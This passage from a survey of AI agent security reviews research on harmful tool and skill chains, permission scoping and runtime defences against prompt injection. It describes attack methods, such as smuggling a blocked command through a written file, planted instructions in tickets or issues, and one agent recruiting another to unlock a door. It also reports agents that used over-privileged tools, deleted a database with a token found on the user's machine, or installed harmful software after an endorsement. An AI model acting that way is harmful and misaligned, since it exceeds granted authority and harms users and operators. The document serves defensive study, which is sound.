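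A method that matched risk labels produced 829,462 candidate combinations from 1,062 popular skills. The researchers attacked a random 500 of them in each framework, using GLM-5.1, and 16.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer's 612 chains with the same model. But if the 16.5% rate held across the simpler method's full list, about 137,000 combinations would work, and KnotScryer reported only 13 chains from the same skills. Even at 1.6%, the lowest rate for any framework (OpenCode), about 13,000 would work.

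KnotScryer's own conditions also exclude real paths. Without the requirement that the agent can see the first skill's output, it reported 126 chains instead of 13, and 40.0% of the attacks on them succeeded. That is about 50 working chains per framework, more than the full version reported in total. The strict conditions spare reviewers many false alarms, so a company can act on what KnotScryer reports, but it can't treat a clean result as proof of safety.

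A Cisco scanner that checks one skill at a time flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 reported chains, though it could not show how that skill formed a path with the rest. It rated every skill safe in 84 chains, and its ratings for the remaining six were incomplete.

### Dangerous chains inside a single MCP server

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for chains of tools within individual MCP servers. In its example, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as those that delete files, and another that writes files. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file, then use the first tool to run that file. The tool checks only the text of the request, so it lets the command through.

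Ordinary code analysis misses this because neither tool calls the other. The agent connects them by using one after the other. Zha and colleagues therefore used a language model to propose connections between tools, then used software to check those connections against the code. Across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, this produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved chains of tools.

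The researchers tested the reports from 100 servers in an isolated environment and reproduced 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the final tool in each of the 19, the harmful effect never occurred, so the earlier steps were necessary. This is strong evidence for those cases, but with a sample of 20, the true reproduction rate could be as low as about 75%. The test also shows only that the chains work when a person runs them, and an agent might refuse to do so.

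### What a map of permissions leaves out

All these methods are static analysis, which examines permissions, code and descriptions without running the agent. Their results can be no better than the information they examine.

**People set many of the labels.** In Parisel's model, someone has to build the tree, label the resources, choose both limits and record which approvals unlock which resources. If nobody records that an approval queue controls a release, the second condition of the collusion test can't detect the path. Automatic labelling avoids some of this work but introduces errors, such as the many false alarms in Wang and colleagues' study.

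**A graph built from declared permissions doesn't show undeclared credentials.** The token that exposed PocketOS's database was on the user's machine, outside the permissions anyone had meant to give the agent for its task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats secrets in environment variables as one of four risks to test, because an agent that can run commands may be able to read them. KnotScryer doesn't cover paths through environment variables or shared files, so it could miss a route like the one through Cline's shared storage.

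**Stored text can connect separate tasks.** *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an instruction from a GitHub issue that came back to an agent through its saved conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send Slack messages, but the user had never authorised it to send information to the recipient named in the instruction. A map that covers one session at a time would miss this connection.

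**Static analysis can miss vulnerabilities in code it cannot parse.** *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, whose code it could not parse properly. Running the servers and watching what they did flagged all seven.

### What live tests add

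*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a path as the probability that the agent takes it multiplied by the probability that harm follows if it does. Static analysis can find the path, but estimating these probabilities requires live tests, which run the agent with its tools in an isolated environment and record what it does.

Small risks add up when there are many paths. If an agent had 1,000 possible paths, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real paths are not independent or equally risky, so this calculation only illustrates the effect of scale.

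Xie and colleagues built 150 cases that paired a skill for finding things with a skill for acting on them, such as changing access settings. They tested nine models, with five trials per case. When the agent had both skills and a neutral description of the task, it caused the harmful outcome in 33.6% of trials on average, compared with at most 1.4% when it had only one skill. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a trial as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on that same target.

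With identical skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so no one could have predicted each model's behavior from a map of the skills.

Live tests can also show how one skill's output changes the agent's judgement. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues asked agents to install harmful software. The agents installed it in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% when a review skill had first endorsed the request, even though the endorsement gave them no new permission. After an endorsement, Opus 4.5 installed the software every time and Opus 4.6 in 25.2% of trials. Opus 4.5 had caused no harm in the neutral version of the earlier test.

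A third experiment tested whether agents mistake advice for authorisation. On average, they approved 15.7% of risky requests when given unrelated background text, and 34.0% after an advisory skill had commented favourably without formally approving anything. The effect again varied by model. Kimi-K2's rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly. An agent that approves other agents' requests, like the one in Parisel's example, could be vulnerable to this.

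All of these experiments used simulated systems, which may lack controls that a real company has. Live tests can also miss rare behaviour. An agent that takes a harmful path once in 20 attempts has a 77% chance of not taking it in five trials. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns that a single run with no malicious action does not show that a skill is safe.

Static analysis and live tests work best together, because nobody can run every combination. *SkillSentry* (2026) uses static findings to decide what to run, then checks whether a skill caused the observed effect and whether that effect went beyond the skill's stated function. A company could do the same with its own agents, starting from an up-to-date inventory. If a test confirms a dangerous path, the company should break it by removing a permission or adding an enforced control. If the test doesn't reproduce the path, the company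 still can't rule the path out and should test again whenever it changes the model, tools or permissions.

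## How small can an agent's permissions be made?

Removing a permission closes every escalation path that needs it. This works only if the connected system divides permissions finely enough that an administrator can remove the dangerous one and the agent can still do its job. Most connectors rely on OAuth scopes, which are often too coarse for that.

### Why a scope can't describe a task

A scope specifies a kind of operation but not its object, amount or recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so the user must allow transfers in general or give up the task, and the bank never learns that the user wanted a single payment.

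A narrower scope, such as one for transfers up to $500, would still let an agent send $499 when told to send $100. A bank that wanted to cover every case would need a scope for each combination of amount, recipient and account. Even 10 bands of amounts, 200 recipients and three accounts would require 6,000 scopes.

Some details aren't known yet when the user gives approval. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a request specify an exact amount and recipient, but someone must know and approve those values in advance. A task with five calls could need five approvals, some for figures the user never mentioned.

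### MiniScope: choosing the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth's scopes but calculates which ones a task needs. Its program sits between the agent and the connected services and holds the user's credentials. The agent starts with no permissions.

1. The agent turns the user's request into a plan that lists its tool calls.
2. MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each call, using a table built from the services' public documentation.
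3. It calculates the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, keeping any that the user has already granted.
4. It asks the user to approve any new scopes, either once, for the session or permanently.
5. It checks each call against the granted scopes, and attaches the real credential only if they permit the call.

The third step needs a calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods (the operations that software can request) are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Scope names can also be misleading, as the scope for reading public events permits more methods than the scope for reading events in general.

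Let *x* be 1 for each scope *v* that MiniScope chooses and 0 for the rest. MiniScope then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*)

on condition that the chosen scopes permit every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

This formula counts a method twice if two chosen scopes both permit it, so it can favor broader permissions over narrower ones. Suppose a task needs methods 1 and 4. Scope A permits methods 1, 2 and 3, scope B permits 2, 3 and 4, and scope C permits 1 to 5. The formula gives A and B a combined total of 6 and C a total of 5, so MiniScope would choose C, even though A and B permit only four distinct methods. Zhu and colleagues designed the solver to work with other formulas, and one that counted each method once would avoid this error.

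Researchers tested MiniScope on computer-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and asked five language models to choose permission scopes for the same plans. The three commercial models chose the same scopes as MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It was presented as read-only, but its scopes allowed it to change and delete emails.

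MiniScope can expose some prompt injections. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. Deletion needs a broader scope, so MiniScope shows the user a permission prompt, which the user can refuse. But the user has to notice that the request is odd, and no prompt appears if the user has already granted that scope permanently. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests triggered a permission prompt, depending on how the simulated user tended to answer, which is often enough for a real user to start approving prompts without reading them.

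MiniScope also can't stop planted text from changing the details of a permitted call. In the earlier refund example, it could limit the billing sub-agent to issuing refunds, but not to a $40 refund on invoice 1182.

### PAuth: checking each call against the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, which treats the user's written task as the authorisation. Each server works out from the task which calls it should receive, and accepts a call only if the details match. For example, the task might be to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

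1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into simple code. Ordinary software then reduces the code to a "slice", which describes the call the bank should expect and everything that determines its details. Chase's slice is a payment to the Citi card of the balance divided by four, provided the balance is over $1,000.
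3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", which records both the value and where it came from, and carries Citi's signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates that a quarter of it is 300, and makes the payment.

If planted text leads the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The agent can't invent a higher balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

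The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They also made 634 calls that no task had asked for. These calls changed a recipient or amount, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 by referring them to the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interruption. All 100 did after the researchers clarified the wording where necessary.

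The other 29 tasks are probably closer to how people write. In one, the agent had to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, and a server can't tell from that phrase which channels are necessary. When a value depends on a language model's judgement, PAuth treats it as one that no call can match, so it has to ask the user. Under that rule, a support agent that writes its own replies would need approval for each one.

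PAuth also relies on the servers' models to translate tasks correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always block a legitimate call instead of allowing a harmful one, because faulty code is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. The argument is convincing for attacks but less so for accidental errors, because the agent's model and the server's model could mistranslate a sentence in the same way, and the wrong call would then match the slice.

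In one test task, for example, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and the bank's slice identifies the friend only as someone who recently sent the user that amount. If another person had also sent $10, the refund could go to them.

To support PAuth, each connected service has to run a language model on every task, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 depending on the model. Each service also sees the full text of the task, and in the example Chase learns the user's Citi balance. A company can put a trusted proxy in front of services that don't support PAuth, but the proxy then holds their OAuth tokens, so anyone who breaks into it gets all the tokens.

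### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a method that needs no changes to the connected services. Before a task starts, software decides which of 15 broad permissions the agent needs and withholds the credentials for the rest. Under the design, which Noyan set out in the earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an agent receives a permission only if all of these are true:

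- The user's department may use it.
- A classifier predicts from the task description that the agent will need it.
- No rule forbids combining it with another permission the agent would hold.

The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 tasks from an invented company and tested on another 100. Each of the 15 permissions has a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the weights total 31. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of this weight compared with granting every permission. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

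Most of the remaining 15.6% is authority the tasks need. The classifier's unnecessary permissions had an average weight of 0.53 out of 31, about a tenth of what remained.

But the 84.4% also includes permissions that the system should have granted. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks, so those tasks would fail or need someone to step in. No configuration met the standard for practical use that Noyan had set before the experiment, which was to withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) of at least 0.90.

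Noyan tested a more capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the classifier. At the settings used for comparison, it withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier, but granted nearly twice as much unnecessary authority.

Better classification may not help much when the permissions are so broad. A single permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the unnecessary authority by weight. It covers both harmless lookups and sensitive records, so the classifier can't grant one without the other. OAuth scopes have the same problem.

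The rules against combinations barred an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. They had no effect while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced the authority of three of the six departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying such rules to what an agent actually does during a task.

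A language model wrote the test tasks, all of which were legitimate. An attacker who could influence a task description might cause the classifier to grant more permissions, but Noyan has not yet tested this.

### Does a smallest grant exist?

MiniScope returns one set of scopes as the smallest for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that a task may have several such sets, none smaller than the others.

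Xu defines a grant's footprint as the set of operations it lets its holder call. One grant is smaller than another if its footprint lies entirely within the other's. A grant is minimal for a task if it permits the task and no smaller grant does. If two minimal grants each permit something the other doesn't, neither is smaller.

To see how often this happens, Xu used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. The Microsoft tables cover Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365 data such as email, files and user accounts. Xu made up tasks by grouping related operations.

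| Tasks from | Number of tasks | Share with several minimal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Google's rate is lower because its scopes are more finely divided. Real agents may combine operations in other ways, so their rates could differ from all of these.

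One of the Google tasks is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two scopes are minimal for it:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

Xu estimated the figures in the last row from the type of web request each method uses, so the 61 for a read-only scope may include some harmless methods. A company that mainly fears leaks would probably choose `bigquery`, which reaches fewer services, while one that mainly fears damage would choose the read-only scope. MiniScope minimises the number of methods, so it would choose `bigquery` and give write access to an agent that only needs to read.

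Xu compared the two grants in each pair on four measures: the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite order for 28.7% of the Google pairs and for 15.7% to 23.4% of the pairs in the two main Graph groups.

#### What counting operations leaves out

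Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4 for privilege. In the two main groups, it gives the same rating to 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs in which neither permission is a smaller version of the other. One such pair is `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, both rated 4. Both can list and create OAuth permission grants, which are records that give an application access to data, but the first reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where software can request an operation) and the second reaches 11.

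The second permission may not be much safer despite its smaller footprint, because a footprint includes only what a permission allows directly. Both permissions let their holder create new grants, so an agent with the smaller one might be able to obtain access well beyond its 11 endpoints. This follows from the definitions of the footprint and the task, but Xu did not test it, and other checks in Microsoft's systems might prevent it. The possibility is still a reason to treat both permissions as highly privileged, and to count what an agent could obtain as well as what it can already reach.

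A vendor can always remove this kind of ambiguity by adding a narrower permission. If two minimal grants both permit a task, a permission covering only the operations they share would also permit it, and would be smaller than either. PAuth similarly avoids the problem by authorising particular calls instead of choosing between the vendor's bundles. Until vendors offer narrower permissions, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

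### Do agents choose the less powerful option?

The earlier finding that 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios comes from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Xu's six models, by contrast, picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | ToolPrivBench | Xu's test |
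|---|---|---|
| Options | Three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, all able to do the task | Minimal and larger grants, all sufficient for the task |
| Instruction | Complete the task | Choose the grant with the least additional authority |
| Errors | The first call to each ordinary tool fails | None |
| What counts as a mistake | Using a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Choosing a grant when a smaller one would do |

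Xu's test shows that models can usually recognise excess authority when asked. ToolPrivBench shows what they do when something goes wrong during a task. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, while a more powerful one writes directly to the database. If the personnel system is briefly unavailable, the agent can try again, use another ordinary tool or write directly to the database.

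Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026) and confirmed that errors cause most over-privileged tool selection in the two smaller Qwen models. These models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios without errors, and turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios with errors.

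ToolPrivBench's measure understates how often agents use powerful tools. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, using a powerful one no longer counts as a mistake, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

Parkinson and colleagues tested two simple remedies. One was an instruction to use the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The other was a label on each tool showing its privilege, with a cost from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

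| Remedy | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The instruction did more to prevent it, probably because it told the model to retry. Even with both, the model used a powerful tool in almost two-fifths of scenarios that never required one.

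A low rate of excess privilege can also mean the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but a company that needs the work done may be tempted to switch to a less cautious model.

General safety training does not reliably stop models from using more privilege than they need. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It raised one Qwen model's refusal rate from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's use of excess privilege also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at excess privilege cut its use by Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. That rate is still too high to rely on training alone, so a company should withhold powerful tools from an agent that doesn't need them.

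In 22.1% of the decisions covered by Xu's 99.0% figure, the model still picked a grant that was worse than another option on at least one of Xu's four measures and better on none.

### Starting small and asking for more

An agent can start with few permissions and request more as it works, since nobody can predict everything it will need. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for connectors. When an agent's client first connects, it should request the scopes listed in the server's initial refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client should request every scope the server lists as supported. It can request more later if a call fails because a scope is missing.

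The list of scopes should contain only those needed for basic use. If a developer lists every scope the server has, a client that follows the rule will ask for all of them at the start.

An agent that requests permissions step by step could also end up with more than if it had made a single request for the whole task. Xu tested this on 23,448 simulated Google workflows. An agent that took the narrowest suitable scope at each step ended up with the smallest possible grant in 98.8% to 99.5% of them. Even an agent that always took the widest minimal option exceeded the smallest grant in only 5.5%. Xu could not run the test on Microsoft Graph, where tasks with several minimal grants are much more common.

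An agent that starts with few permissions will be refused more often. ToolPrivBench used temporary faults, so its results don't show how models react when a server refuses a call because the agent lacks the required scope. But some agents might look for another way to finish the task, as the agent at PocketOS may have done when it found a more powerful token on the user's machine.

MCP's procedure for requesting more scopes also doesn't prevent a dangerous call that the current token already covers. WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, gives the example of a user who grants an administrative scope when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database. The deletion goes ahead because the token is valid and covers the call. MCP gives the server no standard way to require a person's confirmation first.

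## What can stop a harmful chain of actions while it is running?

An agent with only a few permissions can still combine the calls they allow. For example, when the support agent replies on a ticket, a check of the reply alone can't show whose record the agent read beforehand.

A system must track what an agent has already done in order to judge a sequence of actions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes a simple version that marks each ordered pair of tools as allowed, denied or audited. A company could use it to stop an agent from sending email after reading a file, but the same rule would stop the agent from emailing a public price list. To allow the price list but block a customer record, the system must also track where each piece of data came from. It must also track whether an outsider could have written any of the text that led to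 a tool call, so that it can stop the agent from acting on planted instructions.

Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with a list of 23 kinds of attack and found that none covered more than 34% of the list. Defences that examined individual tools missed the risks of combining them. They judged coverage by reading the designs, not testing them, and have not built their own proposal. Other researchers have built and tested systems that track a sequence of actions as it runs.

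### SEAgent: tracing what influenced a call

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, records each task as a graph. Whenever an agent tries to call a tool, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. The policies depend on labels that someone assigns in advance:

| Item | What the label describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external, physical |
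| Tool | Type of action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity of the action | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy of its contents or results | General, personal |
| Tool, database or agent | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the source, so it could contain an attacker's instructions.

The graph begins with an arrow from the user to the first agent. A tool call adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and the result adds one back. Retrieving text from a database adds an arrow from the database to the agent, and a message between agents adds an arrow from sender to recipient. SEAgent can follow the arrows backwards from a tool call to find everything that might have influenced that call.

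Each policy has a goal, a path to look for and a rule about the labels on that path. One of the policies that Ji and colleagues wrote is, in plain words:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deny |
| Path | From any agent A, through any number of steps, to any tool B |
| Rule | A is unfiltered, and B's sensitivity is moderate or high |

This policy stops the smart-lock attack described earlier, in which a search agent from an outside source got another agent to open the front door:

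1. Before the task, someone labels the search agent unfiltered and the door-unlocking tool highly sensitive.
2. The user asks for a web search, and SEAgent records an arrow from the user to the search agent.
3. The search agent asks the lock agent to open the door, which adds an arrow between them.
4. The lock agent tries to call the unlocking tool. The graph now has a path from the search agent, through the lock agent, to that tool.
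5. The path matches the policy, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

A check of the lock agent's own permissions would have allowed the call, because that agent is trusted and opening doors is its job.

A policy can also allow a call or ask the user about it. SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. If that policy is to ask, the user sees the path and can refuse, allow the call once or always allow that pattern. Always allowing it creates a permanent exception that overrides broader policies, so a user who chooses this hastily could leave a dangerous path open.

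SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request. Otherwise, an earlier web search could make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. When a new request depends on earlier material, a language model selects the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores both the text and the record of where it came from. An instruction from a web page can therefore still be traced to that page when a later request brings it back.

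#### Attack success, task success and cost

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo and on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark for planted instructions. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, the success rate without a defense ranged from 7% to 80% across nine attack categories, and SEAgent reduced it to 0% in all nine.

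These results assume correct labels. A language model generated the labels for the benchmarks' tools, and people then corrected them. If the labels are correct, a policy that stops unfiltered text from leading to sensitive actions will block most of these attacks almost by definition. There is less evidence on agents that recruit other agents, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for this behavior and relied on the smart-lock case.

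They measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. For comparison, they included IsolateGPT, a defence that runs each tool separately. It had cut attack success on AgentDojo to 0.82%, but it made many more mistakes on ordinary tasks:

| Tools needed | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Correct calls, SEAgent | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
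| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

This version of the test put each task into a single request and left SEAgent's memory off. With the memory on and the original conversations restored, SEAgent's accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50.00%, compared with 74.39% for the undefended agent. Across all tasks, SEAgent's accuracy was 68.29% and the undefended agent's was 72.97%. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) and took nearly six seconds on one-tool tasks, up from two seconds without it.

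In longer conversations, SEAgent used fewer tokens than the undefended system because it passed on only the relevant history. It used 32% fewer in a simulated multi-agent travel service and 39% fewer in a mortgage one, and met at least as many of the overall goals. But Ji and colleagues ran this test without labels or policies, so the results reflect SEAgent's memory and don't show how often its policies would interrupt agents that work together. The policy checks themselves took only a few thousandths of a second.

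#### What SEAgent takes for granted

Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted developer. A malicious connector could break this assumption by doing something other than what its label describes.

The labels also apply to a whole tool and stay fixed while it runs, so an email tool has the same label whether it reads a message from a colleague or a stranger. Suppose a company accurately labels the support agent's ticket tool external and unfiltered. Another of Ji and colleagues' policies would then stop the agent from issuing any refund after reading a ticket. The company could change that policy from "deny" to "ask", but then a person would have to approve every refund. If it instead labelled the tickets trusted, instructions planted in them would get through.

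The two false alarms on API-Bank show why the second option is tempting. Both occurred after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the alarms, but it would also mean trusting text that anyone can edit.

SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was not following an outsider's text, so the four published policies would probably not have stopped it. The policy against sending out sensitive personal data covers only the email tool, so an agent could still post the same data to a chat channel unless untrusted text had also influenced the call. Ji and colleagues present the four policies as a starting point, and a company would have to add its own for each harm it wanted to prevent.

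### ChainCaps: data that carries its permitted destinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When an agent combines data, the result may go only to destinations permitted for all of its sources.

In their main example, an agent prepares a summary for executives from a confidential salary file and public figures on a web page, then emails it to a distribution list. The agent may use each tool, but the email would reveal salaries. Suppose the company has set these destinations:

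| Data | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Salary file | The user's screen, email to the finance team |
| Public web page | The user's screen, email to anyone, the company's website |
| Summary of both | The user's screen, email to the finance team |

Email to the finance team stays on the list because "email to anyone" includes it. The agent can therefore show the summary to the user or send it to the finance director, but ChainCaps blocks an email to all staff. Translating or shortening the summary doesn't remove these limits, because the new version inherits the same list.

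If B(x) is the list for a piece of data x, and a tool t combines x₁ to xₖ into y, then

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where ∩ keeps only what the lists have in common, and Pass(t) is any further limit on the tool's output. An intersection can remove destinations but never add one. It follows that if ChainCaps lets data reach a destination, every source behind that data had permission to go there from the start. A company can make an exception by issuing a signed, single-use token tied to one particular request and the data behind it.

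Jiang and colleagues argue that a list of destinations is more practical than a single label such as "confidential". With ten possible destinations, a system would need 1,024 labels to cover every combination, whereas ChainCaps stores ten yes-or-no answers.

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. But it can't trace which parts of its input a model used to write a given output, so it applies the narrowest list to everything the agent produces after reading restricted data. Once the agent has opened the salary file, it can't email the public figures to a customer either. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate scenarios. Clearing the list between tasks reduced this to 20%.

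#### Tests with five models

The main test had 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 without. Each model attempted every task three times:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
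| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Every model completed all the ordinary tasks without ChainCaps, so the protection had little downside in this test. ChainCaps added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. Jiang and colleagues chose the attack tasks to provoke failures that arise from combining actions, so the 25% to 68% range is not an estimate of how often agents leak data in actual use.

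ChainCaps can control only data movements that pass through the proxy. Most of the remaining failures involved an agent that wrote a script and ran it later, passed data between commands in a shell, or followed planted instructions. The proxy can check the command that starts a script but may not be able to check what the script sends. This matters most for coding agents, which routinely run scripts. A support agent that can act only through a few MCP tools gives an attacker fewer ways around the proxy.

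The protection also depends on each tool's manifest, a description of the data the tool supplies and where it can send data. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and the agent completed every ordinary task. With manifests written from a checklist, ChainCaps blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and the agent completed only half of the ordinary tasks. When a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps infers from its name and description whether it can send data out, and blocks it if so. In Jiang and colleagues' collection of tools, this method caught every tool that could send data out, but also flagged many harmless ones.

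### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it as two language models and a program that runs between them. If a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the applicants' details, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
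2. Software runs the program and fetches the details, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
4. The software sends the summary to Julie.

If one applicant's record contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider, the second model may copy that instruction into the summary. But the program has no step for sending email, so nothing goes to the outsider. The guarantee that outside text can't add a step to the program is called control-flow integrity. The text can still affect which planned branches the program takes.

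CaMeL needs policies on data to protect the details of a planned step, because control-flow integrity doesn't protect them. In the earlier case, for example, a planted ID gave a stranger access to a front door. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A company can then forbid the agent from sending a value to anyone not listed as one of that value's readers.

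CaMeL's original guarantee covers one agent at a time. If an agent includes outside text in its instructions to another agent, the second agent's planning model treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to send instructions and data separately, so that the second planning model receives only the instructions. They tested the extension without policies on data, using five models and 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and none with the extension.

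Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which could mean the attacks were too weak to test it properly.

Planning in advance makes some work harder. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extension reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the type of work. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", because the plan would have to come from the email.

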